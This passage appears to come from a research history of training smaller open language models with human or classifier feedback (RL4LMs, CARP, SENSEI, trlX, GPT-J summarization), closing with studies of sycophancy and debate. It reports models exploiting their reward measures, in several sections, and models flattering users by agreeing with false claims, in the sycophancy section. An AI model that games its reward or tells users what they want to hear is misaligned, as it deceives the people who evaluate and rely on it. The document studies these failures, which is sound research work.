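
probability of drawing a = π(a | s) / Z if a is in the group, and 0 otherwise

Here s is the text so far and Z is the current policy's total probability for the group.

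Suppose the text so far is "The film was". The older copy gives "good" 50%, "fine" 25%, "superb" 16%, "dull" 6% and "green" 3%. The first three words add up to 91%, so the program excludes "dull" and "green". If the current policy gives "superb" 60%, "good" 20% and "fine" 10%, it draws "superb" 67% of the time.

Unlike the KL penalty, this restriction refers to the policy of a few rounds ago instead of the untrained model, so the list can come to include words that suit the task. How often the program replaced the copy mattered somewhat. Sentiment averaged 0.637 when it did so every 20 rounds, 0.594 every round, and 0.603 every 50 rounds. A very short list also lowered the score, to 0.579 with p at 0.1.

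### Film reviews with and without the penalty

For the film task, the supervised model imitated positive reviews, while PPO and NLPO used a sentiment classifier as the reward. Three crowdworkers also rated each of 100 continuations per model for coherence and sentiment. Higher ratings mean more coherent or more positive text.

| Training | Classifier's sentiment score | Perplexity | Human rating: sentiment | Human rating: coherence |
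|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| Supervised | 0.539 | 35.5 | 3.43 | 3.51 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| NLPO | 0.611 | 33.8 | 3.61 | 3.49 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.626 | 35.0 | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | 0.620 | 34.8 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 4.36 | 3.16 |
| NLPO without KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 | 4.41 | 3.16 |
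| The original human reviews | | | 3.01 | 4.13 |

Reinforcement learning beat supervised training on the classifier's score, but the human evidence is weaker. Ramamurthy and colleagues say people also favored reinforcement learning on this task, but PPO led supervised training by only 0.15 points in the sentiment ratings. By their own test, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 59% of the time if the two methods were equally good. PPO and NLPO scored almost the same as each other, both on the classifier and in the human ratings.

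Removing the KL penalty had a much larger effect than any change of algorithm. The text became far more positive, but raters found it clearly less coherent. One continuation repeats "I highly recommend these movies!" three times.

That is still readable English, unlike the gibberish that OpenAI's policy wrote without a penalty in 2019. The text probably stayed readable because training was short. A step in RL4LMs is one token, so the 64,000 steps of a film run come to about 1,300 continuations, far fewer than in TRL's film run or OpenAI's main runs. Longer training might have produced larger gains with the penalty and worse text without it.

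### Where imitation had to come first

Reinforcement learning alone failed on tasks that the starting model couldn't already do. On CommonGen, where the task is to build a sentence from a list of words, T5 learned to repeat the list. The researchers subtracted a point whenever the output overlapped with the prompt, but the policies still exploited their rewards.

When the reward was METEOR, an overlap measure, PPO alone scored 7.3 on CIDEr, which measures similarity to human sentences. Supervised training alone scored 16.4, and supervised training followed by PPO scored 16.8. The combination also used 98% of the required words, compared with 80% for PPO alone and 91% for the untrained model.

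Ramamurthy and colleagues blame the KL penalty, which pulls the policy toward nonsense if the reference model is bad at the task. Training the model on examples first, and using the result as the reference, means the penalty keeps the policy close to a better model. This fits the theory, in which the best policy under the penalty can only reweight what the reference model already writes.

Adding reinforcement learning to supervised training improved automatic scores on six of the seven tasks. People rated the outputs on five tasks and preferred the combination on three. On two tasks, they rated the supervised model above the one with PPO added, although the PPO model had higher automatic scores. The researchers suggest that PPO had exploited the automatic measures in ways that only people noticed.

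### Less data and fewer parameters

Ramamurthy and colleagues claim, based on the film task, that a learned reward was more useful than five times as much supervised data. PPO's average sentiment score was 0.598 with a classifier trained on 2,000 labeled reviews, while a supervised model trained on 10,000 positive reviews scored 0.539.

The numbers are correct, but they are weak evidence of how much data each method needs. The supervised model had already scored 0.531 with 1,000 reviews, so the other 9,000 added almost nothing. Imitation seems to have reached its limit early, and comparing PPO with a supervised model trained on a tenth of the data would have given nearly the same result. PPO gained just as little from more labels, scoring 0.605 with 20,000. The classifier had also learned English in earlier training, so it needed few examples to recognize praise. The comparison still has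 practical value because labeling a review takes less work than writing one.

They also report that a 220-million-parameter model outscored supervised models of 3 billion parameters or more on the public leaderboard for ToTTo, the table-description task. The model was T5-base, not GPT-2. It had supervised training first and then NLPO, with automatic measures like those on the leaderboard as its reward. The competing models came from other groups and differed in much besides size. The result shows that a small model can outscore larger ones on a narrow task after training on something close to the scoring rule. Measuring the effect of size would require giving a 3-billion-parameter model the same training.

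Only one experiment in the paper used human comparisons as the reward. Crowdworkers compared 417 pairs of CommonGen sentences for fluency and common sense, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices. The policy trained with this reward model won 682 comparisons against the METEOR policy's 587, or 54%. The gain is small but unlikely to be chance, and 417 is less than a tenth of the number of comparisons OpenAI had used for cheerful fiction. However, the reward model was a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, 50 times the size of the policy, so most groups limited to GPT-2 could not have trained it.

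### A reward made from story critiques

Castricato and colleagues wanted a reward that a user could describe in words, such as "this is a sad story". The team came from CarperAI, EleutherAI and several universities, and included two researchers from the earlier Georgia Tech work on *Goofus & Gallant*.

Their reward was CARP, a pair of networks that some of them had built in 2021. One network turns a passage of fiction into a list of 2,048 numbers, and the other does the same for a critique. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is high when they point in the same direction. CARP was trained on nearly 1.4 million passages, each paired with a reader's critique. Training raised a passage's score with its own critique and lowered its score with critiques of other stories. These pairings served as the labels, so nobody had to rate anything.

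The policy was GPT-2 large, which the researchers describe as having 750 million parameters. They first trained it on ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday events, and then trained it further with TRL's version of PPO. The program took the opening words of a story, let GPT-2 write up to 60 more tokens, and scored the result against the chosen criterion. Only the last two layers changed. A run took about an hour on one A100.

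The published settings allow a KL divergence of 50 nats, or about 0.8 nats per token. OpenAI had allowed at most about 0.4 per token in its style tasks, so this policy could move much further from its starting point.

At first, the method was unreliable. CARP gave middling scores to most stories, so PPO learned nothing for some criteria. For others, it exploited the score and the output collapsed.

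### Turning critiques into six labels

The researchers replaced free-form criteria with a few fixed ones to get a stronger signal. They compressed CARP's representations of the critiques to two dimensions and ran a program to find dense clusters of points. It found 91 and left out half the critiques as noise. The researchers read samples from each cluster and named what the critiques had in common, such as horses, food or clumsy wording. They merged duplicates and dropped clusters without a clear theme.

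These names are pseudo-labels, because a program grouped the critiques and people named the groups afterward. For the main test, the team chose six that were far apart: family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting. They then trained a new version, CARP CoOp, on 1,000 examples of each. It learns a string of numbers to use in place of the critique's text and gives each story a probability for every label. The reward depends on the probability of the label the researchers want.

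The change replaces a vague question, how well a story fits a description, with a choice among six labels. This gives PPO a clearer signal but also makes the task easier, because a story about a fistfight only has to look more like fighting than like music or religion. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that choosing such distinct labels makes their results something of an upper bound.

### What readers could recognize

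Twenty-five people each saw 44 short passages and picked the best label for each. The researchers compared their two versions of GPT-2 with GeDi, which steers an unchanged GPT-2 during generation, and with GPT-NeoX, which received the criterion and an opening sentence as a prompt. Topics and characters had separate lists of labels, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time for topics and 33% for characters.

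| Method | Intended topic recognized | Intended type of character recognized |
|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 37.1% | 56.1% |
| GPT-NeoX with a prompt | 48.9% | 46.0% |
| GPT-2 trained with CARP | 53.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-2 trained with CARP CoOp | 61.5% | 67.5% |

GPT-NeoX has about 27 times as many parameters as the trained models, but it did better than them only on religion. Castricato and colleagues go too far when they conclude that people "preferred" the smaller model's stories, because participants only said what each passage was about. They didn't compare stories or judge their quality.

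A passage can be easy to label and still be bad fiction. In one imagery sample, a monster's glow reduces its surroundings to "a damnable criseness". "Criseness" isn't an English word, but the passage is still clearly not about music. Testing whether a passage matches a label demands much less of the writer than testing its quality, and GPT-2 could pass the label test.

The published samples also look repetitive. Someone throws a punch in five of the eight fighting stories from CARP CoOp. When the criterion was a good character, five of the ten stories from the original CARP mention homeless people or a shelter. When it was "evil", three of the original CARP's five stories use the word, and one begins, "This story was about an evil clown." This repetition resembles the wedding parties in Christiano's anecdote, and it is rewarded by a test in which people see passages one at a time and name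 their topic.

### Good, neutral and evil characters

The labels for characters came from *Moral Stories*, a collection of 12,000 short narratives that each pair a moral action with an immoral one. The researchers also needed a "neutral" label, so they gave GPT-J a few examples and had it write new passages and classify each main character as good, neutral or evil. This produced 17,157 labeled passages. GPT-2 therefore learned its standard of conduct from labels generated by GPT-J, a base model with no special training in ethics.

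CARP CoOp learned the new labels from 1,000 examples of each, and people recognized the intended type of character about two thirds of the time. Some failures are odd. One of the five "evil" stories, for example, is about a dog that spits out its toast. In early experiments, the model also often confused extreme violence with humor. Because the critiques used to train CARP aren't public, outsiders can't search them for the cause of these errors.

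Other researchers had already tried to steer stories with moral judgments. In 2020, Peng and colleagues derived their reward from *Goofus & Gallant*. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) used Delphi, a model that predicts people's moral judgments, to guide a GPT-2 model trained on ROCStories as it wrote, without reinforcement learning.

### When the classifier and the readers disagreed

A few months before the story-writing paper, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Generative Language Models with Human Values*, trained GPT-2 medium on *Moral Stories* and two other datasets, one about everyday duties and one about toxic language. (This is not the Liu who wrote Chain of Hindsight.) In the duties dataset, for example, it is acceptable for someone taking children to the zoo to check the weather, but not to bring food for the animals.

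For each dataset, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell approved responses from rejected ones and used its classifications as the reward. Their method, SENSEI, adds an output layer that estimates the reward at each token, much like PPO's value function, and uses those estimates to update the policy. It also includes a KL penalty. They describe the method as offline because it needs no new human labels, although the policy generates new samples during training.

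The same classifiers then graded the results. In a separate test, 210 people rated from 1 to 7 how well the text matched the value in question.

| Method | *Moral Stories*: classifier | People | Duties: classifier | People | Toxicity: classifier | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all the responses | 55.8% | 4.77 | 69.8% | 4.57 | 70.3% | 5.23 |
| Imitating only approved responses | 60.4% | 5.22 | 70.4% | 4.85 | 79.2% | 5.25 |
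| Choosing the best of several outputs | 75.3% | 4.81 | 85.3% | 4.73 | 82.2% | 5.45 |
| SENSEI | 93.5% | 5.25 | 93.1% | 4.91 | 90.3% | 5.61 |

On *Moral Stories*, SENSEI scored 33 percentage points higher than a model that had only imitated the approved responses, according to the classifier, but just 0.03 points higher out of 7 in human ratings. On duties, the gaps were 23 percentage points with the classifier and 0.06 points in human ratings. The human ratings followed the classifier's order only on toxicity.

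The rating scale may explain some of this, since people tend to avoid the ends of a scale. But it wouldn't explain why the classifier and the raters also ranked the other methods differently. The simplest reading is that SENSEI learned to score well on its classifier, and that discarding the bad examples improved moral quality, as people judged it, nearly as much as SENSEI did.

### Aligned with a label

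All three groups said they were aligning models with human preferences or values. In the GRUE tasks, this usually meant producing text that resembled a reference text, and for Liu and colleagues it meant producing text that a classifier scored well. Castricato and colleagues used "alignment" as games such as Dungeons & Dragons do, to describe a character's morality, so a model that reliably wrote about villains counted as a success.

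None of these meanings involves doing what a user asks. The trained GPT-2 received a few words of a story and no request. Training fixed the subject in advance, so each of the nine topics and character types needed its own model, as would any other kind of story.

The small model won the story test partly because it never had to follow an instruction. GPT-NeoX was the only model that did, and it often failed. It once responded to a request for a good character with a garbled line about a pig and a carpenter's shoe. When asked for a neutral character, it wrote a passage that turned into a multiple-choice question about the protagonist's attitude.

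## 2022 to early 2023: summarization and dialogue with GPT-J and GPT-NeoX

The story test included GPT-NeoX without any preference training. By the end of 2022, groups outside the frontier labs were training models of GPT-NeoX's size with PPO. GPT-J has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 and is close in size to the 6.7-billion-parameter model OpenAI used to summarize Reddit posts in 2020. Outside groups could therefore try to repeat the frontier labs' experiments at close to the original scale, if they could get enough human comparisons and fit the training into memory.

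### Comparisons that the labs had paid for

OpenAI hired about 80 people to rate summaries, according to its *learning to summarize with human feedback*. Few academic groups could have paid for that, but Stiennon and colleagues published the ratings. OpenAI later released comparisons from WebGPT, a model that answered questions with the help of web searches, and Anthropic released conversations between people and an AI assistant. Both datasets are listed in *awesome llm human preference datasets* on GitHub.

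| Dataset | What raters compared | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Reddit summaries | Two summaries of a post | 64,832 |
| OpenAI, WebGPT | Two answers to a question | About 20,000 |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless | Two replies from an assistant | About 170,000 |

Anthropic's dataset alone would have taken 850 hours to rate at Branwen's pace of 200 ratings an hour, and conversations take longer to judge than ten seconds of music.

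The published comparisons were limited because the raters had judged text from the labs' models, not from GPT-J, and nobody was available to judge new text as the policy changed. CarperAI, a research group with links to EleutherAI and Stability AI, released a tool for collecting new ratings but trained its own summarizers and assistants mainly on the published comparisons.

### How trlX fitted large models into memory

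CarperAI also built trlX, a library inspired by TRL. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) describes the library's methods and reports experiments on models from 160 million to 20 billion parameters. Most of the models came from EleutherAI's Pythia series, but the largest was GPT-NeoX.

It saved memory mainly by freezing the lower layers of the network. PPO then changed only the top layers, so the lower layers stayed identical in the policy and the reference model, and the program could store one copy for both. The value function used that copy too.

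GPT-J has 28 layers, and CarperAI trained the top 8. At 16 bytes for each parameter in training and 4 for each frozen one, training all of GPT-J beside a separate reference model takes about 121 GB. Training 8 layers and sharing the rest takes about 50 GB. (Neither figure includes the reward model or the text being processed.)

Havrilla and colleagues tested this on a sentiment task. They could freeze about half the layers at every model size without lowering the policy's maximum reward. Training only two layers hurt the larger models more. On harder tasks, freezing also kept the policy closer to the starting model, and in some cases they could drop the KL penalty.

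The library also supported LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W frozen and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + B · A

Here B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, but at rank 1, the lowest possible, B and A together contain only 8,192. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, LoRA at rank 1 trained 0.03% of the parameters, cut memory use to a third, and still reached the maximum reward on the sentiment task. For GPT-J, combining the library's memory-saving methods reduced memory use by up to 75%.

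Larger models still had to be split across several GPUs. The program can put different layers on different GPUs, divide the matrices within a layer, or divide the text being processed. According to CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the library's standard version handled models up to 20 billion parameters, and a version built on Nvidia's NeMo handled larger ones. The NeMo version at first worked only with ILQL, the offline method that Snell and colleagues had developed on GPT-2. According to CarperAI's *Releases*, NeMo support for PPO arrived two releases later, after trlX had added support for LLaMA.

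ILQL was attractive at this scale because it skips sampling, which in PPO could take up to ten times as long as a training pass.

### GPT-J repeats the summarization experiment

CarperAI repeated OpenAI's Reddit experiment with GPT-J in December 2022. Weights & Biases published the first write-up, *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, and followed it in January 2023 with a fuller tutorial, *Implementing RLHF*.

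In the supervised stage, CarperAI trained GPT-J to imitate the posters' own summaries of 116,722 Reddit posts. OpenAI had already removed posts on obscure subjects and kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. CarperAI chose the version with the highest ROUGE score, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the poster's.

The reward model started from this supervised GPT-J and trained on 92,858 comparisons. That is more than OpenAI's count of 64,832, probably because OpenAI also published comparisons it had collected for evaluation. The training loss compared the scores of two summaries at every token from the first point where the summaries differed and averaged the results, whereas the usual loss compares only the final scores. PPO then used only the score at the last token.

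A reward model is unlikely to agree with raters much more often than raters agree with one another. Stiennon and colleagues measured rater agreement on summaries from one of their 6.7-billion-parameter models, and Hugging Face's *Summarization Example* reports a figure for a small GPT-2 trained on the same public comparisons.

| Judge | Agreement with a rater's choice |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
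| Always choosing the longer summary | 57% |
| Small GPT-2 reward model | Slightly over 60% |
| OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | 70% |
| Another rater | 71% |

GPT-2 predicted raters' choices little better than a rule based on length, while a model of about GPT-J's size predicted them nearly as well as another rater could. The comparison is rough because the GPT-2 figure comes from a different set of pairs. Havrilla and colleagues found that GPT-J was the best of the reward models they tried for summaries, but they report accuracy only for dialogue.

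CarperAI normalized the rewards for PPO by subtracting the reward model's score for the poster's own summary. If GPT-J's summary scores 3.1 and the poster's scores 2.4, the reward is 0.7. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters should then prefer GPT-J's summary 67% of the time. The subtraction also removes differences in baseline score between posts.

For the later version in their paper, Havrilla and colleagues instead divided the rewards by a running estimate of the rewards' standard deviation. They trained on each batch four times with a learning rate of 0.000005, and found that batches of at least 128 samples made training more stable. The KL coefficient β was 0.005 according to the main text and 0.01 according to the appendix. Even at 0.01, the KL penalty for a summary that PPO had made a million times as likely would be only 0.14 points. The frozen layers probably helped a lot to keep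 the policy near its starting point.

The average reward rose during PPO, while ROUGE fell slightly below the supervised model's score. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same fall in ROUGE. It may be harmless, because ROUGE measures similarity to the poster's summary, and raters often prefer a different one. But reward exploitation could also explain a rising reward and a falling ROUGE score. CarperAI had also used the validation posts as prompts for PPO and then picked the final model by its average reward on those posts, which could not reveal errors in the reward model. Only human readers could determine whether the summaries had improved, and the tutorial left readers to compare the samples. CarperAI had put the supervised model, reward model and PPO policy online by 12 January 2023.

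### People compare the summaries

The 2023 paper added a human test, which showed that the rise in reward reflected something people wanted. Annotators chose between a summary from the supervised model and one from a model of the same size trained with PPO or ILQL. PPO won more than 70% of these comparisons at both 6 billion and 20 billion parameters. ILQL did slightly worse but used much less computing power. Its summaries were shorter than the supervised model's, but annotators often preferred them because they covered the main points better.

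Havrilla and colleagues call their win rates comparable to those in the original experiments, but this claim is shaky for summaries because the baselines differ. They measure win rates against their own supervised models, which may be easier to beat than the human-written summaries used for the OpenAI figure they plot beside their own.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) also used GPT-J to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from the model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) over those from the model trained with PPO 58% of the time. The quality of the PPO model's summaries also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often the sampler picks less likely tokens. At high temperatures, it could drop to the level of the original GPT-J.

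### An assistant trained on Anthropic's dialogues

CarperAI's other large project was an assistant. According to CarperAI's *Examples*, the GPT-J version used one machine with eight 80 GB A100s, seven to train the policy and one to run the reward model. The paper's experiments used only the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data.

A supervised model was first trained to imitate the replies that Anthropic's raters had chosen. GPT-J again made the best reward model, with 72% accuracy on held-out comparisons. Accuracy rose by about 1.8 percentage points for every 10,000 training comparisons. PPO then ran for 9,000 steps of 128 replies each, or about 1.15 million in total, close to the million summaries in OpenAI's 2020 PPO runs.

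Havrilla and colleagues used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, to generate some of their prompts by writing requests and continuing the conversations. They used GPT-NeoX to filter out implausible requests. The open model's training therefore depended partly on text from a more capable closed model.

PPO without the supervised stage raised the reward only for models with 6 billion parameters or more. Smaller models presumably wrote helpful replies too rarely for PPO to reinforce them. T5 had needed supervised training before PPO on CommonGen for a similar reason.

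For ILQL, the researchers gave each chosen reply a reward of 1 and each rejected reply a reward of −1. This worked better than using the reward model's scores. The reward model was 72% accurate, so it put more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order, while the 1 and −1 labels always match the rater's choice.

At every size from 160 million to 20 billion parameters, annotators preferred the PPO model to the supervised model at least 60% of the time, and ILQL did about as well. Havrilla and colleagues conclude that RLHF can benefit small models too. But each model was compared with one of the same size, so annotators could prefer the 160-million-parameter model's replies even if they were poor.

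PPO also exploited the reward model when the run was too long or the penalty too weak, so the researchers used large batches and stopped early. ILQL seemed less prone to the problem, but they based this on reading samples and gave no measurements.

*Direct Preference Optimization* reported a less favorable outside test of a public model whose developers had trained it with PPO on the same Anthropic data. The researchers could find no prompt or sampling temperature at which this model outperformed the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia base model. One public model may not represent the rest, but a model that beats a supervised model evidently isn't always a better assistant than a base model with a good prompt.

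### What CarperAI reported about GPT-NeoX

Little was published about preference training on the 20-billion-parameter model. Havrilla and colleagues report human win rates, benchmark scores and how long ILQL took to reach the highest reward on the helpful dialogues. They give no training times for PPO and no sample replies from either trained version.

| Model | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-hours | Highest reward |
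|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 16 | 286 | 76 | −1.77 |
| Pythia with LoRA | 16 | 58 | 15 | −1.68 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 | 156 | 83 | −1.88 |
| GPT-NeoX with LoRA on the last 8 layers | 16 | 28 | 7 | −1.89 |

LoRA cut the computing time for GPT-NeoX by about 90% with almost no loss of reward, though the LoRA runs also used a different learning rate. GPT-NeoX earned a slightly lower reward than Pythia despite having more parameters.

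The supervised stage had a large side effect on the benchmark scores. The table gives scores on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| Version of GPT-NeoX | LAMBADA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 26% |
| Supervised | 51% | 4% |
| Supervised, then PPO | 53% | 4% |
| PPO only | 62% | 23% |
| ILQL | 71% | 25% |

Training the model to imitate helpful replies reduced its trivia score to almost zero. The model may have kept the knowledge but failed because it had learned to chat and the test expects a bare answer. Havrilla and colleagues say that PPO alone has a negligible effect on benchmarks. Most of their results support this, but the LAMBADA score fell from 72% to 62%.

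The study notes *LLMs Fine-tuning 学习笔记(一)* summarize a March 2023 Hugging Face post on using RLHF to train 20-billion-parameter models, such as GPT-NeoX, on a 24 GB consumer graphics card. The weights alone would take 40 GB at the usual half precision, so the method had to store them more compactly. The accompanying code for GPT-NeoX reused TRL's sentiment task, which GPT-2 could already do.

### Summaries could be judged, but conversation was harder

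Readers can check a summary against the original text. In one of OpenAI's published comparisons, a man who has been reading his girlfriend's messages asks whether he should admit it. A model's summary ends with "Is the snooping worth it?" The rater noted, "Worth it in what sense?" and chose the human summary, which asked about confessing. The model's sentence is fluent, but anyone who has read the post can see its fault. GPT-J's summaries were good enough for people to make this kind of choice, and people preferred the PPO versions by a clear margin.

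Open conversation was harder for both the model and the rater. Havrilla and colleagues published replies from supervised models of several sizes to a user who felt overwhelmed by guitar-playing advice and wanted the steps broken down. These models were trained on synthetic conversations, without PPO.

| Parameters | From the reply |
|---|---|
| 125 million | "Practicing is key, when you can make more on your practice day" |
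| 1.4 billion | "it's important to have a good eye-in-air position" |
| 6.9 billion | "Step 4: Start building your first album." |
| 20 billion (GPT-NeoX) | "Does have an easier time understanding what you mean?" |

The GPT-NeoX reply is the best of the four. Before its garbled last line, it mentions holding the pick, posture, chords and regular practice. A rater could easily prefer it, but mainly because more of it makes sense. It also recommends stretching before playing to get the right posture, and a rater who doesn't play the guitar may not know whether that is good advice. Asking which of the other three replies is most accurate would be pointless.

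The raters who compared Chain of Hindsight with PPO had likewise declared more ties on dialogue than on summaries.

GPT-NeoX could not replace the human raters either. When prompted to choose the more helpful of two replies, it matched the human choice 55% of the time, or 57% with one worked example in the prompt. The much smaller GPT-J reward model, trained on human comparisons, matched the human choice 71% of the time in the same test.

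The dialogue win rates show that annotators found the trained models' replies more helpful overall, but they provide little evidence about whether those replies were honest or safe. Annotators were instructed to ignore harmfulness when choosing the more helpful reply to a harmful request. They were also asked to rate correctness and harmfulness separately, but the paper does not report those ratings.

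## Safety questions the models were too weak for

CarperAI's annotators could judge which of two GPT-NeoX replies was more helpful even when neither was very good, but many questions in AI safety require a better model. To find out whether training teaches a model to flatter its users, for example, a researcher needs a model that would otherwise give the right answer, because one that is usually wrong will often agree with mistaken users by accident.

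The table lists five questions of this kind and what a model must be able to do before an experiment can answer them.

| Question | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Does making a model harmless make it less helpful? | Carry out ordinary requests and recognize harmful ones |
| Can a model learn from written criticism? | Revise a text in the way a comment asks |
| Does training on approval lead to flattery? | Know the right answer and work out which one the user favors |
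| Does a debate between models help a human judge? | Write relevant and convincing arguments |
| Does a model act on what it thinks its grader rewards? | Form beliefs about the grader and apply them in new situations |

The main studies of these questions didn't use GPT-2. The evidence that it would have failed comes from other model families, which researchers tested at several sizes, some close to GPT-2's.

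### Helpfulness against harmlessness

An assistant's helpfulness can conflict with its harmlessness. If it obeys every request, it will help plan a bank robbery, but refusing every request would make it useless. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., Anthropic, 2022) studied this conflict in models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

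Raters held two kinds of conversation, mostly with 52-billion-parameter models. In one, they asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply, which counted as the worse one in training.

Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa, presumably because telling someone how to rob a bank is both helpful and harmful. A reward model trained on both kinds has to infer from the conversation which standard applies. Larger reward models did better on both at once and were less sensitive to the mix of training data. An experiment with a small reward model could therefore exaggerate the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, because the model can't distinguish the situations where each standard applies.

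RLHF also made small models worse at unrelated tasks. Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks, including LAMBADA and TriviaQA. When the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the average for small models and raised it for those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. When the prompt did include examples, the two largest models scored about the same as before. The researchers call the loss in small models an "alignment tax" and warn in a footnote that extrapolating from small models alone could lead to the wrong conclusion. A group limited to GPT-2 might have measured a real drop in accuracy and inferred that making a model safer always makes it less capable.

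Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had already found that modest attempts to make a model helpful, honest and harmless benefited larger models more. But the size at which the alignment tax disappears probably depends on the training method. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, lost most of its trivia score when CarperAI trained it to imitate helpful replies, a stage that Bai and colleagues did not use.

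Honesty was hard to judge even with the largest model. Anthropic told raters that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts. The raters often preferred replies with links that didn't work, and on average they agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time.

### Learning from written criticism

A comparison shows which of two texts is better, but a written comment can also explain what is wrong. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos et al., 2022) proposed a way to use such comments. A person criticizes a summary, the model writes 20 revisions, and a program picks the revision whose meaning is closest to the criticism. The model then trains on the chosen revisions. If the model can't revise a text as the comment asks, it has no useful revisions to train on.

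The researchers first tested revision on an artificial task. Each sentence contained up to ten offensive words, and the instruction named up to three of them to remove. A revision counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly.

| Estimated parameters | GPT-3 | GPT-3 with instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
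| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

The model sizes are EleutherAI's estimates because OpenAI hadn't disclosed them. A larger follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), again found that only the largest models used the feedback often enough to matter.

Part of the sharp rise comes from scoring each sentence as a whole. A model that handles each word correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, gets a 20-word sentence entirely right 36% of the time. At 80% per word, that falls to 1%. The small models may therefore have been closer to success than they appear in the table, but a revision with four mistakes in 20 words would still make poor training text.

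Scheurer and colleagues used only the largest models for their main experiment, which needed criticism of just 100 summaries of Reddit posts. Evaluators preferred the final model's summaries to the posters' own 51% of the time. When the model revised a summary using the criticism, it incorporated at least one point 72% of the time, compared with 15% when it revised without seeing the criticism.

GPT-J, at about the size listed in the table's third row, had learned from comparisons to write better summaries of the same kind of post. Comparisons are easier for a weak model to learn from because the policy trains on a score and doesn't have to read the comparisons themselves.

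### Flattery

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that larger ones were more likely to repeat a user's opinion. RLHF did not reduce the tendency and sometimes increased it.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind repeated these tests on another family of models, PaLM, in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. Each prompt revealed the user's views, then asked for the model's opinion on a political, philosophical or language-research question with no correct answer. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion- to the 62-billion-parameter model, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction training raised it by 26.0% in the smallest model.

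One explanation from Wei and colleagues is that larger models are better at working out which answer the user would give. A small model's lack of flattery may therefore reflect poor reading rather than honesty.

They also tried false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt gave no opinion, every instruction-trained model except the smallest rejected nearly all of them. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and endorsed the sum, all the models tended to agree. The researchers then trained the models on examples in which the truth of a claim did not depend on the user's opinion. This worked for the larger models, but the 8-billion-parameter model then agreed with every false sum. It may have been too weak to know which claims were true, even though it was larger than GPT-J.

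To separate flattery from ignorance, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked factual questions once without an opinion and again with a wrong one. Their measure is

sycophancy rate = right answers that became wrong / all answers that were right at first

A weak model gives few correct answers, which leaves few cases for measuring whether it abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees. After its training as an assistant, GPT-NeoX answered only 4% of trivia questions correctly, so 1,000 questions would yield about 40 usable cases.

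Seo and colleagues tested 14 instruction-trained models on about 42,000 questions. Stating a wrong opinion lowered the accuracy of every model. The most effective wording used "we think" to present the opinion as shared, and cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. Larger models were less likely to abandon a correct answer, the opposite of the trend Wei and colleagues had found on matters of opinion. The two results are compatible because a larger model has usually learned more facts that help it keep a correct answer, but those facts don't help on questions that have no correct answer.

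The smallest model in the test was a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, fewer than the largest GPT-2. Its developers had trained it on far more text and taught it to follow instructions. So parameter count alone can't explain why GPT-2 was unsuitable for such a test.

### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a human judge decides between them. This is meant to help the judge settle questions that would be too hard to check unaided. OpenAI gave debate as one of the reasons for its first GPT-2 experiment, but the language models available to outsiders in 2019 could not sustain an argument.

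In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues at New York University tested the debate format with arguments written by people. They hired 14 writers to read stories of about 5,000 words. For each question about a story, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, with quotations as evidence. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their side. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story, too little time to read it all.

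Judges were most accurate when they had the story and the quotations but no arguments. The arguments had no clear benefit, although the quotations helped. In a survey afterward, a quarter of the judges who replied said they mistrusted the arguments.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) suspected that judges might need to see each side answer the other, so for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* they added counter-arguments and gave a smaller group of judges up to five minutes. With the original payment rules, judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

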